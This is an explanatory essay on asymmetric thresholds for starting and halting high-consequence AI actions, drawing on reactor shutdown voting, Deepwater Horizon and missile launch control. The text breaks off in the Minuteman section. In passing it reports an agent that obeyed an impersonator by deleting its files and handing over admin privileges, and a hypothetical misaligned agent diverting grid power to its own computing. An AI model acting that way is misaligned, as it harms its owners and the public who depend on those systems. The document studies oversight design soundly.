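# Asymmetric thresholds for starting and stopping high-consequence AI actions

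## How many people it takes to start an action, and how many to stop it

An asymmetric threshold is a decision rule that requires more people to start an action than to stop it. Engineers, military planners and software developers have built such rules into dangerous systems, and some researchers now propose them for what governments may do with artificial intelligence. The usual reason is that starting an action by mistake can do permanent harm, while stopping one by mistake mostly causes delay. The usual objection is that these rules also make useful actions easy to stop.

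Suppose a national cybersecurity agency finds hostile code in the control computers of the country's power companies. The agency wants to use an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks by itself, to delete the code and rebuild the damaged software. Because an error could black out a region, the law puts seven officials in charge. Five must approve before the agent may begin, and any one may halt it once it is running.

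The start threshold, here five, is the number of approvers in a fixed group who must agree before an action can begin. The stop threshold, here one, is the number of people in that group, or in another named group, who must agree to halt the action. The restart threshold is the number who must agree before a halted action can resume. The law might set it at five again, set it at four, or leave it unspecified.

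The power-grid case is invented, but *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for a possible US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. A supermajority of a board of technical experts would have to approve a model before it could pass each checkpoint, such as the start of training or access to new computer systems. Any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt to a training run, which a designated colleague would carry out. Whoever ordered the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. If nobody below the board settled the matter, the board would decide whether to resume training.

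### Safety and liveness

Such a rule must protect what computer scientists call safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing bad happens, and liveness means that the thing people need eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined both terms exactly, building on Leslie Lamport's 1977 work. In their account, a breach of safety happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing that follows can repair it. Liveness has no such moment of failure, because the good thing may still happen later.

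A panel that never approves anything has perfect safety but no liveness. The newsletter Computer Things makes the same point about software that does nothing. In the power-grid case, safety fails if the agent causes a blackout. If an official halts the agent for no good reason and the hostile code stays in place, liveness fails, and safety may fail too if the attacker later uses the code.

Raising the start threshold increases safety but reduces liveness. A panel of n members with a start threshold of m can contain up to m − 1 traitors without their being able to start an action on their own, and it can still act after losing up to n − m members to illness, travel or bribery. These two tolerances always add up to n − 1, so for a panel of fixed size, tolerating one more traitor means tolerating one fewer absentee. For example, a five-of-seven threshold tolerates four traitors and two absentees,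 while a six-of-seven threshold tolerates five traitors and one absentee.

Designers of databases that run on many servers face the same trade-off. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) explains that larger quorums, meaning more servers that must agree, improve safety but allow fewer failures before progress stops. *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (2023) discusses protocols with separate failure tolerances for safety and progress, because in some applications protection against bad outcomes matters more than protection against delay.

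The delay from requiring a second person's approval matters most in an emergency. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, includes a control that requires two authorized people to approve certain commands. The control is meant to reduce the risk from insiders, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. In the same entry, NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two people when public safety depends on an immediate response.

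### Refusing and halting

Starting the agent takes approval from five of the seven officials, so three must withhold approval to prevent it. After the start, any one official can stop the agent. An official who was outvoted can therefore halt it soon after it starts. In practice, the five-of-seven rule requires unanimity, because the agent runs only as long as all seven officials tolerate it.

A legislature that wants to avoid this result has to make a halt more than a second vote. It can require evidence that the panel did not have in the morning, or make the halt expire after a set time unless a further decision extends it. It can also let a larger group override a halt ordered by a smaller one.

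Workplace law in the United States distinguishes refusing a task from halting an operation. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court recognized a worker's right to refuse a task that the worker reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. That right does not extend to shutting down the plant. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", who may not be the people closest to the hazard. Hastings-Woodhouse makes the same distinction for an AI project, where a contractor's right to refuse duties would not include a right to halt everyone else's work.

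Refusing and halting also have different consequences. If three officials refuse, the power companies still have hostile code in their computers, but their controls still work. If one official halts the agent halfway, some substations may be left with their old software deleted and no new software installed.

### What a design has to settle besides the numbers

Two systems that both require five people to start an action and one to stop it can still behave quite differently in a crisis. Besides setting these thresholds, a designer must decide who can stop the action, what happens if nobody responds, and what state a halt leaves things in.

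Who can use the stop determines whether anyone who sees the danger can act on it. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, provides for a stop that "a single human action" triggers, and on an escalator anyone standing there can take that action. The seven officials are worse placed than an escalator passenger to notice danger if they meet in a ministry and the first signs of trouble appear in a control room. Giving the stop to control-room staff at fifty power companies would fix that, but many more people could then use it wrongly.

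A person with the legal power to stop an AI agent may also lack the practical means to do so. Perez counts at least six places where someone can interrupt a running agent, from the model itself to the electricity supply, and different firms usually control them. If the model's provider stops it from producing new instructions, other computers may still carry out those it has already issued. An order from one official therefore works only at the places controlled by firms that can obey it.

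An agent can also obey too many people. Perez describes a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. One person with no authority was enough to stop the agent, whatever threshold the owner had intended. A stop needs a check on who is giving the order, and that check has to run outside the agent.

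The default on silence is what a system does when it receives no valid instruction, for example because contact is lost. If there is silence or a failure, a fail-safe design prevents or stops the action, while a fail-deadly design starts or continues it. The term "fail-deadly" comes from nuclear strategy, where it describes a force that will retaliate even if no commander is left alive to order it.

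Ordinary software also needs a default. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a scheme for controlling AI agents inside companies, sends sensitive actions to a human for approval. If the request times out, the software terminates or holds the action, depending on the company's settings. Some researchers propose building a similar default into the chips that run AI. Under the proposals that Perez surveys, a chip would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its authorization, so an AI system would halt if neither acted.

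An attacker who can cut the connection can exploit either default. If the power-grid agent is fail-safe, jamming its link to the panel halts it without the attacker having to corrupt any of the seven officials. If the agent is fail-deadly, jamming the link prevents all seven from stopping it.

The stopped state is the condition a system is left in after a halt, and it may be safe or dangerous. Perez imagines a misaligned agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power to its own computing, which takes the desalination plants offline. After the agent is halted, the plants come back over several days, and the population has no other water supply in the meantime. The word "fail-safe" therefore needs care, because it describes only whether an action stops and not the effects of stopping it.

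Lawmakers have paid little attention to these questions. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but does not define that state. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from several countries and found none that specifies who may authorize a return to service. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company withdrew both from all users because it could not sort users by nationality. No statute set the conditions for restoring access, which returned in stages and was complete on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the weakness behind the order.

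### The arithmetic for seven members

Three errors are possible when a panel can both start and stop an action. In a wrongful start, hostile members push through a harmful action. In a missed stop, a harmful action continues because too few people tried, or were able, to halt it. In a wrongful halt, somebody stops a legitimate action by mistake or through sabotage. A hostile insider or outsider who can cause wrongful halts at will has a saboteur's veto.

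Suppose each of the seven officials independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, through bribery, blackmail or a stolen password. A wrongful start needs at least five compromised officials. There are 21 ways to choose five people out of seven, and each has a probability of 0.05⁵ × 0.95². Adding the much smaller chances of six and of seven gives a total of about 0.0006%, or one in 166,000.

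When any one of the seven officials can halt an action, a single compromised official is enough to cause a wrongful halt. The chance that all seven are uncompromised is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 30%. The chance that enough officials are compromised to force a halt falls to 4.4% when two must agree and 0.4% when three must.

Now assume that all seven officials are honest, that the agent has begun to do damage, and that each official independently has a 50% chance of noticing. If any one of them can halt the agent, it keeps running only when all seven miss the problem, which happens in 1 of 128 cases.

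| Stop threshold | Chance of a wrongful halt (each member compromised with probability 5%) | Chance that the panel stops a harmful action (each member notices with probability 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 77.3% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 22.7% |

Under the symmetric rule in the last row, which requires five people to start an action and five to stop it, more than three in four harmful actions would continue. Requiring two people to stop an action instead of one cuts wrongful halts to about a seventh but raises missed stops from 0.8% to 6.2%. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each error does, and that varies by government function. The 5% and 50% are illustrative, chosen to make the tradeoff easy to see.

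The table also shows how much the easy stop adds to a saboteur's power. Without it, saboteurs can block the agent only if three of them refuse approval together, and the chance of there being three is 0.4%. A one-person stop raises the chance that somebody hostile can block the agent to 30%.

Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes the danger and considers a weaker version, in which staff could only request a pause and a compliance or risk-monitoring team would review the request within a short period. She questions whether a review would be fast enough if an AI system were escaping control. She prefers the immediate halt for a project that wants to take the fewest risks, and would require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour to limit what a saboteur can gain.

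The stop threshold must also be low enough to work when compromised officials start the harmful action. If five compromised members of a seven-person panel vote to start the agent, only two honest members remain. With a stop threshold of one, those two halt the agent 75% of the time, and with a threshold of two, 25% of the time. With a threshold of three, they cannot halt it even if both see what is happening. More generally, if a panel of n has a start threshold of m and exactly m members are compromised, the rest can use the stop only if its threshold is no higher than n − m, which is two for a five-of-seven panel. If the threshold is higher, someone outside the panel must be able to stop the agent.

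### When the seven are not independent

Multiplying probabilities in this way is valid only if one official's corruption or error doesn't make another's more likely. That is rarely true of people who sit on the same panel.

Independence fails most completely when the officials share a superior. Suppose that one minister can dismiss all seven officials, that they do as the minister says, and that the minister has a 5% chance of being compromised. The chance of a wrongful start is then 5%, even though the order still carries seven signatures. That is more than 8,000 times the chance with seven independent officials, which is one in 166,000. If the seven are only likely to obey, or the minister has only a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of a wrongful start is smaller but still far above one in 166,000.

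A shared blind spot similarly weakens the stop. If all seven watch the agent through the same dashboard, and the dashboard shows the problem half the time, the panel stops a harmful action 50% of the time whether one, two or three must agree, because either all of them see the fault or none does. If a single attacker would corrupt all seven officials together, they produce a wrongful halt 5% of the time under any threshold. That is better than the 30% for independent officials with a one-person stop, but much worse than the 0.4% with a three-person stop. Dependence between members therefore does far more harm when the threshold is high than when it is low.

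Officials who consult AI advisers may come to share a blind spot without noticing. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and judged their answers against the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

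Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to convert this overlap into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2 votes. Seven judges with the same correlation would give 2.1. The formula describes how much information a group's pooled opinion contains, so it does not replace the calculations for five of seven, but it gives an idea of how many independent judges the panel is equivalent to.

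The correlation is even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, seven AI advisers with that correlation amount to 1.2 effective votes, while seven people with the human correlations amount to between 2.5 and 4.4. Many of the models in both papers are now old, but newer ones may not make more independent errors, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

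*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that more consequential actions should need stronger authorization with fewer shared failure modes, and reviewers who have enough information and a practical ability to refuse or interrupt. For the power-grid panel, that would mean choosing officials who answer to different superiors and do not all rely on the same screen or AI model, since adding an eighth official from the same office would achieve little.

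Unlike mechanical parts, people also change their behaviour because of one another. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, argued that extra guards at a nuclear site may each do less because every guard expects the others to cope. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that this can happen but showed that whether extra guards help depends on how strong the effect is, for which no public data existed. In one version of Bunn's calculation, each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15%. If the same were true of the seven officials, each one's chance of noticing and acting would fall from 50% to 19%, and the one-person stop would work 77% of the time instead of 99.2%.

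Bunn also pointed out that a larger guard force is more likely to include someone working for an adversary, but that only a large enough force can assign two people to every critical task, so that each can watch the other.

The 50% figure may be too high for many real holders of a stop. On February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. According to Perez, riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator, still with a stop threshold of one, caught a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

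Trained professionals hesitate to stop an action too. Pilots are supposed to abort a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. If seven officials each had an independent 3% chance of trying to stop a harmful action, and any one of them could stop it, they would stop it about 19% of the time.

### Honest false alarms

Honest officials can also halt a sound action by mistake. If each of seven honest officials has a 5% chance of mistaking a sound action for a harmful one, the chance that at least one of them halts it is again 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. If each official also has a separate 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of a wrongful halt at a threshold of one rises to 51%.

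Corruption lasts, however, while every decision brings a new chance of a false alarm. A panel without a traitor today will probably have none tomorrow, and a panel with a traitor can remove that person. But over ten separate actions, a panel of honest officials, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would wrongly halt at least one action 97% of the time if any one official could stop it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg analysed this pattern, mainly for starting actions, in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Their model has N people who all want the common good, each of whom can undertake an initiative alone. Each person estimates the initiative's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful initiative to be beneficial, the chance that somebody undertakes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N,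 which approaches 1 as N grows.

In the model, individual errors are unbiased and no one is selfish. The group's bias comes from the rule that whoever has the highest estimate decides. Adding people moves that estimate further from the truth, even though it brings the average closer. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that a group's collective judgment improves as the group grows, provided that its members are right more often than not and err independently.

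Their paper extends the argument to cases in which any one member of a group can spoil an initiative, and calls these cases "formally equivalent" to the original with "merely the sign reversed". Its main example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of five permanent members can block a resolution. A veto refuses a proposal, whereas a halt stops an action already under way, but the same mathematics applies if any one official can order the halt. The most pessimistic official then decides, and that official's estimate tends to be further from the truth when there are more officials.

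Their numbers apply directly here. Suppose the power-grid agent does good worth one unit, and each official's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single official then wrongly judges the agent harmful 16% of the time. With seven officials and a stop threshold of one, somebody halts the agent 70% of the time, even though every official is honest. A threshold of two lowers this to 31%, and a threshold of three to 8%.

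Besides changing the threshold, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which a person who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. One way is to deliberate with the others. Another is for each person to ask what would have to be true for their own vote to be decisive. For example, an official about to halt the agent should imagine being the most worried of the seven, with the other six content to let it run, and judge the evidence in that light.

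How much this should change the official's mind depends on what the other six know. Suppose an official starts with even odds that the agent is doing harm, then sees a warning sign that each official would see in half of harmful cases and 5% of harmless ones. The chance of harm is now 91%. If six colleagues have examined the agent independently and seen nothing wrong, the chance falls to about 18%, and whether that justifies a halt depends on how much damage the agent could do. If the six have not looked, their silence is not evidence and the chance stays at 91%. The riders at Davis station who took their cue from other riders were relying on people who knew no more than they did.

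*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the principle, arguing that people who acted without the consent of others have mostly done good. It also notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. Conformity has an additional drawback for stopping. A one-person stop is meant to let someone act on a danger that the rest have missed, but an official who defers to the majority before pressing the button in effect raises the stop threshold to four.

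The proposal by Hastings-Woodhouse avoids some of this by putting the consultation after the halt. The worried employee stops the training run first, and more senior people then weigh the evidence. Pausing a training run for an hour does little harm, but pausing the power-grid agent for an hour could do a good deal of harm if half the substations are partway through an update to their control software.

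## Emergency shutdown in reactors, chemical plants and oil rigs

A nuclear reactor or refinery can become dangerous within seconds, too quickly to consult a group of officials, so engineers automate the emergency shutdown. Several sensors measure the same thing, such as the pressure in a vessel, and the plant stops once enough of them show a dangerous reading. Engineers call this voting. A two-out-of-three system has three sensors, any two of which can stop the plant, so its stop threshold is two. Because engineers can measure how often sensors fail, they can calculate how often the system will miss a necessary shutdown or trigger an unnecessary one.

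### How sensors vote

A sensor can miss a danger or report one that does not exist. If it shows a normal reading whatever the pressure, the fault stays hidden until a technician tests the sensor or the plant needs it. A false report of danger counts as a vote for a shutdown.

With one-out-of-two voting, either of two sensors can stop the plant. The shutdown still works if one sensor is dead, but a false alarm from either one triggers it. With two-out-of-two voting, a single false alarm has no effect, but a single dead sensor disables the shutdown. Two-out-of-three voting tolerates one dead sensor or one false alarm, and two-out-of-four voting tolerates two dead sensors or one false alarm.

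*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives general formulas for any number of sensors and any threshold. The simple versions can be derived by ignoring failures with a shared cause. Let λ be the yearly rate at which one sensor develops a hidden fault, and T the time between tests. The chance that a sensor has failed by time t after its last test is about λt, which averages λT/2 between tests. A one-out-of-two system fails only if both sensors have failed. The chance of this is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3. A two-out-of-three system fails if both sensors in any of the three possible pairs have failed. The chance of this is about 3(λt)², which averages (λT)².

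Let s be the yearly rate of false alarms from one sensor, and D the average time to repair it. A one-out-of-two system shuts down falsely at a rate of 2s. A two-out-of-three system shuts down falsely when one of its three sensors raises a false alarm and one of the other two raises another before the first is repaired, which gives a rate of 3s × 2sD, or 6s²D.

The table uses an example from PTQ (2024), a refining-industry magazine, and adds a two-out-of-four row from Ye's formulas. Each sensor develops a hidden fault once in 50 years and a false alarm once in 100 years. Technicians test it once a year, and a false alarm lasts half a year on average.

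| Vote needed to stop the plant | Chance of failing to stop when needed | In the example | False shutdowns per year | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | λT/2 | 1% | s | 0.01 |
| One out of two | (λT)²/3 | 0.013% | 2s | 0.02 |
| Two out of two | λT | 2% | 2s²D | 0.0001 |
| Two out of three | (λT)² | 0.04% | 6s²D | 0.0003 |
| Two out of four | (λT)³ | 0.0008% | 12s²D | 0.0006 |

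Requiring two of three sensors to trigger a shutdown, instead of one of two, triples the chance of missing a real emergency, but it cuts false shutdowns from one every 50 years to one every 3,300 or so. The chance of a miss is still 25 times lower than with a single sensor. This is an unusually good tradeoff, though it requires buying a third sensor.

PTQ warns engineers not to use these short formulas for real designs. The fuller formulas in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) account for repair times and for faults that the equipment detects by itself, and they give the same three-to-one ratio between the two systems for independent failures.

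### Why reactors use four sensors

*Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, explains how designers arrived at two-out-of-four. A single sensor could fail unnoticed and leave the reactor unprotected. Adding a second sensor, and letting either one "trip" the reactor (shut it down), solves that problem but causes an unnecessary trip whenever one of them gives a false alarm. This design also leaves only one sensor in service while technicians test the other.

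Two-out-of-three voting copes with any single failure, except during a test. Technicians put the channel they are testing (the sensor and its electronics) into the tripped state, so one more signal, true or false, stops the reactor. The NRC's *Reactor Trips at Turkey Point Units 3 and 4* (1979) describes a similar event at the Florida plant on August 3, 1979, when a voltage spike hit a second channel during testing and Unit 4 tripped from full power.

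With a fourth channel, technicians can take one out of the vote and still have a two-out-of-three system. They do this with a key, and the plant makes only one key available for each type of trip. The equipment would not prevent someone with several keys from switching off several channels, so the real stop threshold depends partly on who controls the keys.

The design also limits false trips by requiring both signals to be about the same quantity, so a low-pressure signal from one channel and a high-power signal from another do not trip the reactor.

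A nuclear reactor is designed to fail safe, so if its protection system loses all power, the control rods shut the reactor down. Losing one of the four power supplies opens half the circuit breakers but doesn't stop the reactor. A signal from any one of the other three channels is then enough to shut it down. After shutdown, the reactor is safe only while cooling continues, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction ends.

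### When all the sensors fail together

The figures in the table hold only if sensors fail independently. In practice, one power fault or one technician's calibration error can affect all of them. Engineers account for this with beta (β), the share of failures that hit every sensor at once. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, puts the chance that a one-out-of-two system fails at about (4/3)p² + βp, where p is the chance that a single sensor has failed.

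In the example, p is 1%. If one failure in ten has a shared cause (a beta of 10%), the first term is 0.013% and the second is 0.1%, so shared causes account for nearly nine-tenths of the risk. By Ye's formulas, the same beta raises the chance of failure from 0.04% to 0.13% for two-out-of-three and from 0.0008% to 0.10% for two-out-of-four. Adding the fourth sensor therefore cuts the risk to a fiftieth when there are no shared causes, but only by about a quarter at this beta.

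Changing the voting arrangement does little to prevent failures that share a cause. In the full formulas from The 61508 Association, the common-cause term is the same for one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting. To reduce it, a designer has to make the channels more different, for example by using different types of sensors.

A shared fault can also occur downstream of the sensors. On February 25, 1983, the protection system at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey sent a shutdown signal, but both breakers that should have opened in response stayed closed. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* traces the failure to a sticking trip attachment on the breakers. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds after the automatic signal. Adding sensors would not have helped, because their signals all went through the same two breakers.

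Federal rules now require some reactors to have a second shutdown system that is independent of the first. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, the second system cuts power to the control rods at a different point from the first when two of four pressure instruments read too high. In a risk study of that plant cited in the NRC manual, failures to shut down accounted for 33% of the estimated frequency of core melts.

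### Who may stop a reactor and who may restart it

Control-room rules make it much easier to stop a reactor by hand than to raise its power. Under the typical rules in the NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual* (2013), an operator needs the unit supervisor's approval to change the reactor's power and should have another licensed operator check the action. Someone with a senior licence must also oversee the change directly. In an emergency, the operator doesn't need the supervisor's approval. Utilities expect every licensed operator to shut the reactor down by hand if conditions are abnormal, so one operator is enough to stop it.

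Restarting a reactor takes more people than shutting it down. After the Salem failure, the NRC used *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) to ask plant owners to show that they had procedures for fully understanding the causes of an unscheduled shutdown before restarting. Its guidelines for judging their replies called for a review team to find and correct the root cause and check that the major safety systems had responded properly.

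Two people on that team should agree to the restart. One is a manager of at least shift-supervisor rank who holds or has held a senior licence. The other is either the shift technical advisor or an engineer with special training in analysing such events. If either disagrees, the reactor stays off until a plant committee has reviewed the trip. The NRC created the advisor's position after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to give each shift someone with independent technical expertise, so the second person is meant to judge the restart separately from the manager.

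The guidelines describe good practice, but the NRC did not insist on every detail of them. It accepted Salem's own procedure, which gives the operations manager final authority over restart. At Salem, a separate department reviews each trip, and a committee reviews those whose cause remains uncertain.

When a plant has shut down because of serious safety or management problems, the NRC follows a further procedure to decide what the owner must fix and to verify the repairs before restart. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *You Might be Operating an Unsafe Reactor If…* (2016) counts 52 occasions on which an American reactor stayed shut for a year or longer. It describes the criteria for allowing a restart as easy to find, but reports finding none for ordering a running reactor to shut down. In AI governance, by contrast, Perez found that the rules on who may allow a restart are missing.

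### What false shutdowns cost

False shutdowns do harm beyond lost production. Ye points out that staff must investigate each one and restart the plant, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Operators who see many false shutdowns also lose trust in the system and may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. IEC 61511, a principal standard for these systems, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of false shutdowns but gives no formula for calculating it. Ye finds that engineers often ignore the requirement.

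The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, had bypassed several safety systems. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes how they set certain gas detectors to report to a control panel without sounding an alarm, so that false alarms would not wake people. They had also bypassed a system that cut off electrical power when safety features in the ventilation failed. The chief electrician had heard that this system had been bypassed for five years and that the whole fleet operated that way.

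A very sensitive shutdown system can end up providing no protection because operators switch it off. This strengthens the case for two-out-of-three voting, since a system that misses slightly more emergencies in theory may miss fewer in practice if operators leave it on.

### The attack on a Saudi plant's safety controllers

In August 2017, intruders attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These computers receive the sensors' readings and order a shutdown. Giles (2019), a journalist at MIT Technology Review, calls such systems the last line of defence against life-threatening disasters.

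According to Cyber Security Hub, the intruders first took remote control of a workstation running the plant's safety shutdown system, Schneider Electric's Triconex. They then tried to reprogram the controllers with malware that investigators named Triton. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) reports that the code failed a validation check and the safety system shut the plant down. An internal investigation then found the malware.

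In an analysis quoted by Security Affairs, the security firm FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the intruders were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut down the plant by accident.

An attacker can trigger an emergency stop or disable it. Triggering it halts production but also alerts the owner, as it did here. If the attacker disables it instead, there may be no visible effect until the plant has an emergency and cannot shut down. Voting among sensors gives little protection against that, because someone who can rewrite the controllers' code can deliberately create a common-cause failure by making the controllers ignore every sensor.

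The fail-safe default protected the Saudi plant, because its safety system shut the plant down when it could not validate the code. But that default took effect only because the intruders made an error. If their code had passed the check, the plant could have kept running while they had control of its safety system. For an AI system, this means that anyone who can change its shutdown software has as much power as the people authorized to order a shutdown, and needs to face at least as many checks.

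### The right to stop work

Sensors cannot detect every danger, so many employers also give workers stop-work authority. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022), a guide from the United Steelworkers union, defines it as workers' right to stop unsafe work and processes. This right goes further than the legal right to refuse a dangerous task. The halt lasts until somebody has thoroughly investigated the hazard and dealt with it. The guide grew out of a procedure that a union local and managers developed at Shell's refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana.

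Workers on the Deepwater Horizon had the right to stop work, but they did not use it in time. On April 20, 2010, the crew, who worked for the rig's owner, Transocean, were preparing to leave the Macondo well, about 40 miles off the Louisiana coast. They ran a pressure test to see whether the cement at the bottom would keep oil and gas out of the well, and the result was unclear. They ran it again, and both they and the representative of BP, the oil company in charge of the well, judged that it had succeeded.

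The crew then began using seawater to replace the heavy drilling mud in the pipe that led to the surface. The pressure readings changed, but the people monitoring the well did not recognize that oil and gas were entering it. According to the US Coast Guard, a tour for visiting executives had also drawn key staff away. One senior member of the drilling crew acknowledged that he would otherwise have been on the drill floor during the key tests. The right to stop work was of little use at this stage because nobody who had it recognized the danger.

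At about 9:50 p.m., mud and gas shot up onto the rig. The crew closed the blowout preventer, a set of valves on the seabed, but the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016) found that oil and gas had already passed it and continued to gush onto the rig. Gas alarms sounded on the bridge. The staff there could have shut down the engines, a likely source of ignition, but Transocean had not trained them to know when to do so, and nobody shut them down. The Coast Guard concluded that an immediate engine shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area.

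### Who could disconnect the rig

After the explosions, the remaining option was the emergency disconnect system (EDS), which was supposed to seal the well and release the rig from it. The supervisor of the seabed equipment came to the bridge and said he was using it. The captain told him to calm down and said, "We're not EDSing." The supervisor went to the control panel anyway, and BP's representative, who had just told him the well was shut in, agreed that he should press the button. He pressed it, and the panel appeared to respond normally, but the signal never left the panel because there was no hydraulic power.

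About five minutes later, the installation manager reached the bridge. The captain asked him for permission to disconnect and received it. When the captain gave the order to the supervisor, the supervisor replied that he had already pressed the button.

The captain didn't know he could have activated the system on his own authority. The installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the captain was in charge while it was travelling or in an emergency. The rig had two commanders only because officials in the Marshall Islands, where it was registered, had made a clerical error in classifying it. When the emergency began, command did not pass immediately to the captain.

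The captain also consulted a third person, a visiting Transocean manager named Daun Winslow. Winslow testified that the captain had asked him whether to order the disconnect, and that he told the captain to go ahead if he had not already done so (Los Angeles Times, *Chaos described as BP hearings resume*, 2010). Crew members were meanwhile waiting for orders. Several people became involved in the decision to stop, although one person could legally have made it alone.

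But the hesitation probably did not cause the disaster. The explosions had knocked out the electricity before the supervisor reached the bridge, and the disconnect failed when he tried it. The CSB found that an automatic system designed to cut the pipe and seal the well had probably activated after the explosion, and it failed too. The US Coast Guard concluded only that the confusion over command may have affected the decision to disconnect. The better opportunities to stop came earlier, when the pressure readings changed and when the first gas alarms sounded.

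Disconnecting also carried risk. A disconnected rig needs its thrusters to move to safety, and the bridge controls showed that they were unavailable. Eleven people died, and the well leaked for 87 days. The Coast Guard investigators recommended rules to designate clearly who is in charge in both normal operation and emergencies.

### How often people use the right

A poll of 2,600 workers in 14 countries by the RAD Group, a consulting firm, suggests that reluctance to stop work is common. The workplace-safety magazine Safety+Health reports that nearly all the workers said their workplace had a stop-work policy, but more than 60% said they would not speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe.

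The poll measured what people expected to do, and they could intervene more or less often than they expected. Some who say they would intervene will stay silent when a supervisor is watching. Others may stop small jobs so routinely that they do not think of it as using a formal right.

Even so, the result changes the case for a low stop threshold. If each of the seven officials in the power-grid example noticed half of all problems and acted on 40% of those, a one-person stop would work 79% of the time instead of 99.2%, and a two-person stop only 42% of the time. Engineers raised the threshold for sensors because false alarms were frequent. Where people are more likely to stay silent than to raise a false alarm, the main problem is failure to stop, and requiring a second person to agree makes it worse.

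Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal would introduce a similar right at an AI laboratory, with a designated colleague carrying out the halt. As Deepwater Horizon shows, that handover could fail if the colleague thought the situation was under control, as the captain did, or looked for a superior to ask. The laboratory would therefore need to give the colleague a written duty to halt the run first and raise doubts afterwards.

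An AI laboratory would also need to practise shutting down its systems. Reactor technicians regularly test the whole chain from sensor to breaker, whereas the crew of the Deepwater Horizon held weekly fire drills but never rehearsed a blowout that would force them to abandon the rig. A laboratory that had never tried to halt a large training run would not know whether the order would reach every computer, or how long that would take.

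## Minuteman missiles: two launch votes, an inhibit command and no recall

The Minuteman is an American nuclear missile that has stood ready in underground silos since 1962. It can reach the other side of the world in about half an hour. The Air Force has to prevent anyone from launching it without the president's order or blocking a launch the president has ordered. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account of the launch system, gives the official names for these aims, nuclear surety and positive control.

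They are forms of safety and liveness. Reactor designers can favour safety, but missile designers thought they could not, because an enemy who knew how to shut the missiles down could attack without fear of retaliation.

### From the president's order to the launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, a rule the Defense Department reaffirmed in 2024 (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025). The votes described here only make it harder for missile crews to launch without an order, and nobody votes on whether the order is wise.

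A squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch control centres, each with a crew of two officers. When an order arrives, the crew hears an alarm and a coded message. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the officers check that the message is genuine, unlock a red safe and each take a launch key. They must also enable the missiles, which makes them ready to accept a launch command. An officer quoted by Wiese compares this to cocking a pistol.

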